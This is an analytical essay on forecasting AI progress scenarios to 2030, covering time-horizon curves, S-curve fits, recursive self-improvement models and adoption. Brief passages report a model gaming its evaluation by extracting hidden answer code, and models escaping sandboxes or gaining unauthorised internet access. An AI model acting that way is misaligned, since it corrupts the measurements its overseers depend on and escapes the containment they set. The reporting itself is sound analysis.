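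The OECD's four scenarios don't cover every possibility. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, which fits none of the four well. To fix this, a forecaster can replace the scenario descriptions with ranges on one named measure of AI ability. Using illustrative cut-offs, progress has stalled if the measure rises at less than a tenth of its recent pace, slowed if it rises at between a tenth and three-quarters of that pace, continued if it rises at between three-quarters and one and a quarter times that pace, and accelerated if it rises faster.

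The forecaster then asks the question twice, once for the period up to the end of 2027 and once for the following two years, so that rapid progress followed by a plateau has its own path. Memory and robotics can follow as separate yes-or-no forks, which allow for AI that has poor memory and is digital-only, a combination missing from the OECD variants.

The British scenarios overlap, so they need a different fix. A forecaster can replace them with separate forks for capability and adoption, write down cut-offs for the middle of each scale as well as the ends, and fix a date for judging both. The forecaster then classifies a future that combines Slow Burn's public opposition with Open Frontier's adaptable models by its capability and adoption on that date. If AI progress slows until 2030 and takes off in 2032, a tree for 2030 still counts that future as a slowdown.

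CFG's scenarios need the same treatment, because each has two endings. In Plateau, the leading developer stakes its future on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains and investors pull out. In the other, it produces agents that work reliably over much longer periods. Despite the scenario's name, that second ending belongs on a path where progress resumes.

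Separating capability from adoption shows which futures the British scenarios cover. In the table, wide adoption means an adoption score of 3 or more.

| AI progress to 2030 | British scenarios with limited adoption | British scenarios with wide adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | None | None |
| Slows | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
| Continues | None | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Accelerates | None | Take-Off |

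The rows are the four OECD scenarios, and the three British capability paths closely fit the lower three. In both studies, AI can do tasks that take days, a month or any length of time, depending on the scenario. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is on the Government Office for Science's list of outside experts who reviewed or advised on its work.

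Four of the eight cells are empty, and the forecaster has to write scenarios for them before assigning probabilities. Two of these matter most for agents. In one, AI progress stalls but adoption spreads widely, perhaps because developers build simple, dependable agents from existing models. In the other, AI keeps improving at its recent pace but companies hold back from adopting it.

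## Plateau and breakthrough as curves

A forecaster who puts "AI stops improving" or "progress speeds up" on a tree has to say how good agents would be on that branch, and when. Annex D of the OECD paper does this with METR's time horizon. Hobbs and colleagues start from GPT-5's 50% horizon on software tasks, 137 minutes, and from METR's finding that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Each scenario then has its own rule:

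- Stalls: the horizon doubles once more and stops there.
- Slows: each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- Continues: every doubling takes seven months.
- Accelerates: each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The paper gives a precedent for each curve. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

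### The doubling formula

Call the first doubling time d, in months, and let r be the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. The doublings take d, dr, dr² and so on, so n of them take:

T = d + dr + dr² + … + dr^(n−1)

Multiplying by r and subtracting the original line cancels everything except the two ends, which leaves rT − T = dr^n − d. Therefore:

T = d(r^n − 1) / (r − 1)

If r is 1, T = nd. Otherwise, solving for n gives the number of doublings that fit into a given time T, n = log(1 + T(r − 1)/d) / log r.

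The OECD's software figures for mid-2030 fit a run of 56 months, counted from October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends.

| Scenario | r | Doublings in 56 months | Horizon from the formula | OECD's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | – | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Slows | 1.3 | 4.7 | 58 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | 1 | 8 | 585 hours | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 0.9 | 15.3 | about 90,000 hours | over a month |

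The annex applies the same rules to six other kinds of task and finds a wider gap between the two branches where the horizon has been doubling faster. For operating a computer, the horizon starts at 1.8 minutes and doubles every four months, so by mid-2030 it is 3 minutes if progress stalls and more than a month if progress continues. For driving, the horizon doubles every 20 months, and the mid-2030 values are 3 hours and one day.

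When r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches d/(1 − r). With d at 7 and r at 0.9, that is 70 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 70 months, so the curve becomes infinite in August 2031. This doesn't imply that any machine will become infinitely capable, because the measure stops being meaningful somewhere on the way up. Hobbs and colleagues don't extrapolate past one month for that reason.

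They call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and report how much depends on it. If each doubling came 30% faster, the Accelerates scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration at all in 2037. These dates fit a target of about 20 doublings, a horizon roughly a million times GPT-5's, or more than a thousand years of one person's work. The formula then gives:

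| r | Reaches the OECD's one-month limit | Completes 20 doublings | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 0.9 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 0.97 | 2030 | 2034 | 2045 |
| 1 | 2030 | 2037 | never |
| 1.3 | 2041 | 2393 | never |

Changing r from 0.97 to 1 moves the date for the one-month limit by only half a year, but it moves the date for 20 doublings by almost three years. Only the r = 0.97 curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody can estimate r to within 3% from a couple of dozen models. A forecaster can therefore use such a curve for the next few doublings, but the date on which it reaches infinity depends mostly on the r that somebody picked.

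The choice of d matters just as much and gets less attention. The average doubling time since 2019 is seven months, but on the same older tasks, METR puts the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days, or 3.6 months. At a steady 3.6 months, there would be 15.6 doublings in the 56 months, slightly more than in the Accelerates scenario. So two forecasters could expect the same AI in 2030 and disagree only about whether to call that progress acceleration.

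### A missing colon and a month without sleep

The annex contains two errors that affect how readers interpret its numbers. In one, the text gives 217 minutes as the length of task GPT-5 can complete half the time, while the table gives 137. The table is right for the tasks METR was using then, since METR gives the horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes. Somebody probably wrote 2:17 without the colon. The published scenarios also follow from 137, since doubling 217 minutes would give over seven hours, not four.

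The second, larger slip is that the annex defines a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which counts every hour of the day and night. METR measures task lengths in working time, and a person on a 40-hour week works about 173 hours a month. The 24 days in the Continues scenario are about three and a half months of full-time work, and the two days in Slows are more than a week. Counted in working hours, an agent on the Continues curve reaches a one-month task in the middle of 2029, over a year earlier than under the annex's definition.

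### What happened to the branches

The OECD published the paper in February 2026, so it can be tested against later models. The test has to use the same set of tasks throughout, because the new tasks METR introduced in January 2026 raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes (a recalculation of the earlier 137) to 214. On the new tasks, the Stalls level is twice 214 minutes, or about seven hours.

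Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below that level, at 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, passed it in February 2026, the month the paper came out. But the 95% confidence interval that METR first published for it ran from 6 to nearly 98 hours, according to Aigazine, so Opus 4.6 alone doesn't settle the matter. Claude Mythos Preview's result of at least 16 hours, later in the spring, makes it hard to argue that the plateau held. (On the older tasks, Opus 4.5 had already edged past the level in November 2025, with 289 minutes against 274, but its interval was so wide that this showed very little.)

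The plateau lasted longer at higher reliability. The annex gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, which puts the Stalls level at 52 minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, but Mythos Preview's, at about 4 hours, is well above the Stalls level. It would still be well above if the newer tasks had raised GPT-5's 80% horizon by 55%, as they did its 50% horizon, because the level would then be about 80 minutes.

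Progress did not plateau at roughly the 2025 level, at least on software tasks with a checkable answer. The growth in the other three branches was also too slow. In all of them the first doubling takes seven months, which would have put the horizon at about 1.8 times GPT-5's by February 2026, but Opus 4.6's was 3.4 times GPT-5's.

Later models are harder to use as tests of the curves. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on its standard set-up, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. For November's update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person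 about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Forty hours is eleven times GPT-5's horizon on the January tasks, whereas even the Accelerates curve would have reached only about five times. The ratio is rough, because the report is second-hand and the November tasks are longer.

### Faster, or still speeding up?

The Accelerates branch requires a doubling time that keeps shrinking, because a short but constant one does not make the curve explode. Under the OECD's rule, the doubling time would fall from seven months to half that only after 35 months, in 2028. The November report already gives 3.6 months, but METR's older tasks gave the same figure for the period since 2024. This evidence suggests that the seven-month average was out of date when the OECD used it, and that growth has since been fast and fairly steady.

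Other measures conflict on whether the pace is still rising. OpenAI tracks its models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says this version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That would be a mild acceleration, if the two versions are comparable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi describes a much larger acceleration from a METR investigation at Anthropic, with capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). Much of that depends on models Anthropic has not released. Zvi concedes that with public models alone, one could argue for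 a single step up at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. Naam finds that in the work of OpenAI's own researchers, horizons at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

A steep forecast curve can be only a few months early and still be far too high on a given date. In the comments on tdo's post about GPT-5, one reader pointed out that *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against it. The best 80% horizon METR had measured by the end of the year was 32 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the curve was too high by a factor of seven and a half. But Mythos Preview reached about four hours by May 2026, though on the newer tasks, which would make the forecast about five months early.

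### A rival fit with S-curves

Ge and colleagues looked at METR's data up to November 2025 and saw the opposite danger. Besides the single S-curve that had passed its steepest point in June 2025, they fitted a second model, which treats the horizon as a product of two technologies. One is the base language model, and the other is reasoning, the training that gets a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. In simplified form:

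h = b × (1 + g × s)

Here b is the ability of the base model, s is the quality of its reasoning, and g sets how much reasoning adds. Both b and s follow S-curves over time. The fit put the steepest point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. On this account, reasoning began to drive progress just as gains from base models slowed, and the two curves combined looked like one exponential. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and levels off afterwards.

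A theorem in the paper explains how that can happen. Take k technologies, multiply their S-curves together, and space the midpoints evenly, a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

σ is the standard S-curve, e^x/(1 + e^x), and x is time. For α of at least 2, Ge and colleagues prove that f grows like e^(kx) before time zero, keeps growing until the last midpoint, and after that stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In the middle stretch it behaves roughly like exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).

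When quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. An S-curve grows at its full rate well before its midpoint and hardly at all well after it, so the growth rate of the product is about one curve's full rate times the number of technologies that haven't matured yet. With three technologies, that number falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0 as they mature. Over a short period, growth at each of these rates looks exponential.

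This also means that growth in the theorem's model can only slow down. But growth in METR's data sped up, with the doubling time falling from an average of seven months since 2019 to under four since 2024. The fitted model can accommodate a speed-up because the "1 +" lets reasoning contribute nothing until developers introduce it, though the theorem omits that part. It shows that gains from a fixed list of technologies must eventually run out, so the remaining question is whether another technology will join the list. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave that question to people who know the field.

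Their evidence for the S-curve over the exponential is weak. The single S-curve has a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes against METR's horizons, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since they fitted their curve to minutes and METR fits its own to the logarithm of minutes. An error measured in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models, and even a tenfold miss on an early model barely changes it. METR's interval for GPT-5 alone ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so a 13-minute difference between the curves is hard to take seriously.

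Later models exceeded both forecasts. The data stop at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. METR added Opus 4.5 a month later, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, and its 289 minutes exceeded the three- or four-hour ceiling that the single S-curve implies. The two-technology model does better, since it predicts no plateau before the summer of 2026. But it followed an exponential that doubled every seven months. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the newer tasks, that trend would have reached between 10 and 11 hours by July, and Opus 4.6 was past that in February. The forecast was therefore too low even before the predicted levelling-off, which hasn't come if the November figures are right.

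### Why early data can't tell the curves apart

None of this rules out an S-curve with a higher ceiling. For a standard S-curve with ceiling K, the following holds exactly:

S-curve = exponential × (1 − h/K)

The exponential here is the curve that the S-curve follows at the start, and h is the S-curve's current height. The S-curve lies 5% below the exponential when the horizon is at 5% of its ceiling, and 10% below when it is at 10%. METR's intervals for recent models run from about half the estimate to double it, or wider, so a 10% gap is too small to detect. The curves separate clearly only at around half the ceiling, when the horizon can double just once more.

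Trying to read the ceiling off the data early fails for the same reason. Suppose an agent's horizon is 1 hour, then 2 hours, and we make a third measurement after another equal interval. Exactly one S-curve passes through any three such points, and this is the ceiling it implies:

| Third measurement | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 4.0 hours | none (a pure exponential) |
| 3.9 hours | 40 hours |
| 3.6 hours | 10 hours |
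| 3.0 hours | 4 hours |

*All figures illustrative.*

A third measurement of 4.2 hours would put the points on a curve of explosive growth. A measurement error of about 10% therefore covers the whole range from a plateau at 10 hours to a breakthrough, and METR's error is far larger. Measuring more models helps, but less than one would hope, because they all attempt the same tasks and any flaws in those tasks affect every measurement. One reason METR gives for not fitting such curves is that small differences in early data produce "wildly different asymptotes". METR also says, correctly, that it has seen no sign of the growth slowing, but even growth heading for a plateau would show hardly any slowing before the halfway point.

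Nguyen and Fithian, who re-estimated METR's horizons, warn that the present relation between human time and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where the data currently end. If the models keep improving at the same rate, horizons will flatten if difficulty rises steeply beyond that point and grow rapidly if it hardly rises. A bend in METR's chart could therefore come from the tasks, so a forecaster should look for it in a second measure, such as a capability index, before deciding that a plateau or breakthrough branch has begun.

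### Re-anchoring the plateau

A plateau branch needs a level and a date, and both go stale. The OECD's rule of stopping at twice the current horizon works only if progress is about to end. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, any such plateau is out of date in less than four months unless it has already started. It makes more sense to fix the date on which progress stops and calculate the level from it:

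level = current horizon × 2^(months until the stop ÷ doubling time)

The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, a second-hand figure from the November update. The levels are only as reliable as that figure and the stop dates, which are illustrative.

| Progress stops | Level if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Level if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
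| End of 2027 | about 490 hours | about 145 hours |
| End of 2028 | about 4,900 hours | about 475 hours |

The OECD's Continues scenario for mid-2030, restated on METR's January tasks, comes to about 910 hours. At the faster pace, a plateau that began at the end of 2028 would be more than five times as high as that. A plateau means only that progress has ended, so a forecaster who takes it to mean that agents are weak will set adoption on that branch too low.

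These are 50% horizons on tidy software tasks. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that 80% horizons are five to ten times shorter, so if progress stopped at today's level, agents would complete four- to eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The cut-off in the consistency table was half-day office jobs with nobody checking each case. Even the lowest plateau in the table comes near that task length, but with a success rate too low for a company that can't catch the errors.

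The breakthrough branch also changes, because the time until its end date is d/(1 − r) months, which is proportional to d. With d at 3.6 months and r at 0.9, the curve becomes infinite after 36 months, in November 2029, compared with August 2031 using the OECD's numbers. With r at 0.97, it becomes infinite in late 2036.

Before the next results arrive, the forecaster should write down what would count as overtaking a plateau. One workable rule requires two models, measured on the same tasks as the anchor, whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the plateau level. Opus 4.6 would not have qualified, because its interval began at six hours and the level was seven. When METR changes its tasks, the forecaster has to recalculate the level from a model measured on both sets, as with GPT-5 above. Otherwise the change of tasks alone can make a plateau appear to have been overtaken.

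## What could cause a plateau or a breakthrough

The curves in the previous section depend heavily on r, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. Hobbs and colleagues chose values for r without a theory of what determines them, but a simple model of AI research can supply one. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how progress slows as new advances get harder to find and speeds up as better AI helps researchers find them.

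### A minimal feedback model

Suppose that each doubling of ability takes λ times as much research work as the one before, and that AI makes research s times as fast with each doubling. The next doubling then takes λ/s times as long as the last:

r = λ / s

If λ is 1.5 and s is 1.67, r is 0.9, as in the OECD's Accelerates scenario. If s is only 1.15, r is 1.3, as in the Slows scenario. These values of λ and s are illustrative. The simplified model treats ability as one quantity, keeps λ and s constant, and leaves out growth in staff and chips.

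If growth in people and chips multiplies research by a further factor g during each doubling, r becomes λ/(s × g). With λ at 1.5, s at 1.15 and g at 1.3, r is almost exactly 1. Progress is then steady only because companies keep hiring and buying chips, and if they stopped, r would rise to 1.3. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up with those inputs held fixed, which in this model means that s exceeds λ. Even fully automated research slows down if λ is larger than s, although the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion.

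### A fork or a range?

λ and s can take any value, so the model doesn't divide the near future neatly in two. With a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, values for r of 1.3, 1.1, 1 and 0.97 give about 6, 8, 12 and 15 doublings by mid-2030. "Slows" and "continues" are therefore parts of one range, and a forecaster can put the boundary wherever it is useful. Below about 0.95 the results spread out quickly, which makes breakthrough more like a separate branch, although it begins at no particular value.

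Some events lead to distinct outcomes, with little likely in between. For example, a government either bans the largest training runs or doesn't. A funding crisis can also have this effect, because investors who sell give others a reason to sell. A forecaster should put forks at events like these and treat the other branches as intervals in a continuous range, with enough intervals to cover the middle.

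### How much AI speeds up AI research

The developers have published their own figures for s. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went to running coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

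But eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, and spending doesn't measure results. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If coding hypothetically took 60% of a project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would finish only 2.5 times as fast.

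Surveys that ask researchers how much more productive they are cover the whole research process, but people judge this badly. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring of 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's later investigation at Anthropic suggested that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but the findings are too uncertain to establish a sustained doubling.

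The results were less impressive in a direct test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Programmers had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a version that people had already optimised heavily and up to $10,000 to spend, and the models contributed little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that can pick only the low apples. An agent may look like an excellent researcher on a neglected program but a poor one on a program that experts have spent years improving.

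### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much s would have to rise for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and argue in three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, has roughly tripled each year. Research staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled. Keeping efficiency growing at a steady rate has therefore required research effort to grow just as fast.
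2. An increase of about 15% in efficiency adds one ECI point. Each point would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive to keep progress steady without more staff or chips.
3. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was unclear. If productivity has quadrupled since then, the gain is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09).

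Since 9% is less than 15%, they conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining. However, the threshold depends on the estimate for algorithmic efficiency. They cite estimates as high as tenfold a year, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, cite one of sixfold. Repeating the calculation with these figures gives:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain needed per ECI point | If productivity has quadrupled (9% a point) | If it has doubled (4% a point) |
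|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | Too weak | Too weak |
| 6-fold | 9% | About at the threshold | Too weak |
| 10-fold | 7% | Self-sustaining | Too weak |

The tenfold case still assumes that research inputs only tripled. They may have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. The 9% is an average over a period when the first models probably helped very little. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the gain would average 19% a point, above every threshold in the table. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. "Not yet self-sustaining" is a reasonable best guess, but one good measurement could overturn it.

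We can also convert the central estimate into λ and s. If ECI rises 14 points a year, Epoch AI's figure, and METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon doubles about every 4.2 ECI points. If doubling research effort also doubles the speed of progress, λ is about 1.9 and s about 1.4, so r is about 1.3. With these values, if the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing, AI's help alone would produce roughly the OECD's Slows curve. For r to be 0.9, productivity would have to rise by about 20% per ECI point.

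### Why more AI researchers may not be enough

The value of λ reflects a pattern seen in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research. In AI, researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to final training runs. If a developer had a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same chips, those researchers could wait a very long time to run their experiments. Nobody knows how far better ideas can replace experiments, and the one study Cunningham and colleagues cite that tried to measure this was inconclusive.

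Some improvements to algorithms also pay off only in very large training runs. To show what this could mean, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case:

ability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If both are 100, ability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 does not increase ability while T stays at 100. In that case, automated researchers could invent better methods that nobody had enough chips to use. But developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have more chips, and they might find different ones if the supply stopped growing.

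AI's help may also come in spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. A forecaster who sees a few months of very fast progress shouldn't assume that s will stay high.

### The case for a breakthrough

Those who expect a breakthrough argue that research labour will soon grow faster than any human workforce could. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects each leading American laboratory's effective workforce to grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. The new workers would be AI systems that never sleep, become more capable every month, and have improving themselves as their only objective. Genewein and colleagues add that the computing available for AI research is growing quickly even without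 this extra labour. Each year, chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains increase effective computing power about elevenfold a year, or more than a thousandfold in three years.

The best reply is that a larger workforce doesn't guarantee proportionally more progress, for the reasons above. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that in finite systems, growth of this kind typically turns into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite. But they say nobody knows when that would happen in AI research, and a limit that applies only after AI has surpassed people wouldn't prevent a breakthrough.

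### What could stop progress

In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030. This agrees with Hobbs and colleagues' OECD paper but isn't independent confirmation, because the report drew on OECD research and its writing team contributed to that paper.

Weaker returns to scale could cause a plateau. Since 2010, developers have more than quadrupled the computing power behind their largest models each year. Scaling laws describe how performance has improved as a result, but Hobbs and colleagues stress that these laws are past trends, not fixed rules. Even if the trend holds, sustaining it is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times the computing power adds about 15 ECI points, roughly a year's progress, and that the next 15 points take another tenfold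 increase. Some experts also think that today's models rely mainly on memorisation, which would limit what scaling can achieve, though others dispute this.

Progress could also continue in some fields and stop in others. Reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that models can't become good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for it. A more efficient learner wouldn't solve this, because much of the data doesn't exist. An agent can learn from millions of programs that either run or fail, for example, but nobody has recorded what makes a supplier agree to a discount. Simulations wouldn't solve it either, because automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand.

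This is a strong argument against a rapid breakthrough in every field, but a weaker argument against a gradual breakthrough, since companies that use agents produce some of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a system built only to do well on benchmarks might discover a way to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning after deployment. Still, a company should allow for a narrow breakthrough, in which agents write nearly perfect software but remain mediocre account managers.

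Power and chips are another possible limit. The world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, but developers have to find electricity and building sites for it. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Reasoning training could grow very fast at first because it used only a small share of the available training computing, but Hobbs and colleagues expected its growth to slow by 2026 as it approached the total.

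In the feedback model, scarce chips cause a slowdown more readily than a plateau. As long as λ exceeds s, halving the growth rate of staff and chips eventually doubles the doubling time, which then stays constant. The doubling time keeps increasing only if staff and chips stop growing.

Investors could cause a plateau. Cunningham and colleagues report that outside investment, not revenue, pays for most of the developers' spending. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If businesses remain disappointed, investors may eventually stop paying for larger data centres. They were still investing in November 2026, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*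 (2026).

In this route, adoption affects ability, whereas a simple scenario tree puts ability first. A forecaster can account for this by splitting the tree into two periods, as with the OECD scenarios, and assigning a higher probability to a stall after 2028 on branches where adoption was low before then.

The combined argument for a plateau is that progress has relied on inputs growing several times faster than the economy, which can't continue for long, and that automated research will need the same scarce chips. This is convincing about the long run but doesn't establish when the limit will arrive. If spending on chips stopped growing tomorrow, Genewein and colleagues' other two factors would still increase effective computing about 4.5-fold a year at first. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly after that, because research inputs would no longer be tripling. A shortage of money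 or chips alone is therefore more likely to cause a slowdown than a sudden stop. A plateau before 2030 would probably require several of these problems at once, or a political decision.

### Slowing down on purpose

In 2026, AI developers began to slow their own work. In August, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, a restricted test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month, OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

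These measures did not last long. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after fixing flaws that its own agents had found while trying to escape, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

On 30 November, Anthropic's Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News reports that no incident prompted the delay, that smaller research projects are continuing, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become.

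Pauses of this length hardly change a forecast for 2030. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a complete six-week stop by every developer would make it about 23% lower on any later date, and an 11-day stop would make it 7% lower. Both differences are well within METR's margin of error.

A plateau would require a long pause that covered every leading developer. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure everyone complies. The scenario tree should have a separate fork for such a law, because it could halt progress even if the feedback were strong enough for a breakthrough. The 2026 pauses make that branch more plausible than it was a year ago, but they are weak evidence that developers would accept a pause of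 a year or more.

### Three kinds of plateau

The plateau branch applies only if the technology itself has stalled. AI may also appear to stop improving because the tests can no longer measure gains or because developers are keeping their best models to themselves.

Harder tests can hide progress on a chart. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that models take only months to master tests that their designers expected to last for years. For this reason, Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on a combined index, dropped a well-known science test in September and added harder tasks. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 53 on the index, according to R&D World. In September, Artificial Analysis gave the same score to the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were more capable but were scored on a harder index.

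A long freeze on model releases would hold back adoption much as a technical plateau would, because companies couldn't get the newer models. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks the company reported, and said it didn't plan to release the model to the public. One developer can't easily cause a freeze, though, because buyers could usually get a similar model elsewhere. In March, the best models from four companies were within 25 points of each other in Stanford HAI's ranking by human votes, which means that voters would prefer the highest-ranked of the four to the lowest only about 54% of the time.

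Amodei's proposed law could have a wider effect, because it would let a regulator ban the release of models it considered too dangerous. But developers might keep using those models in their own research. When the regulator lifted the ban, companies could gain several doublings of ability at once, whereas after a true plateau there would be no stronger models to release.

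## From capability to adoption

Companies need months or years to put a newly released model to work. A forecaster therefore needs a second curve for the spread of agents among companies, and has to decide how each capability branch would change it.

### Two models of diffusion

A new technology often spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again once few potential users are left. The logistic model describes this S-shape:

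A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here A is the share of companies using agents at time t, K is the adoption ceiling, r is the speed of spread, and t₀ is the time at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. The ratio of the share that has adopted to the share that will adopt but hasn't yet, A/(K − A), is easier to calculate with because it grows by the same factor, e^r, every year.

In the logistic model, companies adopt only because others have. Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, added a second motive in 1969, in a model of the sales of consumer durables. The share of companies that newly adopt in a year is roughly:

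(p + q × A/K) × (K − A)

Each company that will eventually adopt AI agents has a yearly chance p of doing so without an example to follow, and q measures how much the example of others adds to that chance. If p is zero, adoption follows a logistic curve. A supplier's sales campaign might raise p, while a competitor's visible savings would raise q.

The ceiling depends on how good AI is, what it costs and what the law allows, so it can change. For the McKinsey figure that the tree forecasts, a ceiling of 60% would mean that four in ten large organisations never scale agents in any function. Reaching 60% would require about three-fifths of the organisations that were piloting or experimenting in 2026 to start scaling agents.

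Neither model allows for companies that give up. SnapLogic (2026), which sells software for connecting agents to company systems, surveyed 1,000 IT decision-makers and found that 54% had abandoned AI projects because the business value was unclear. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that social resistance could make the spread of AI branch or even reverse. A forecaster can account for this by lowering the adoption ceiling on some branches, if necessary below the current share.

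### What 27% and 40% imply

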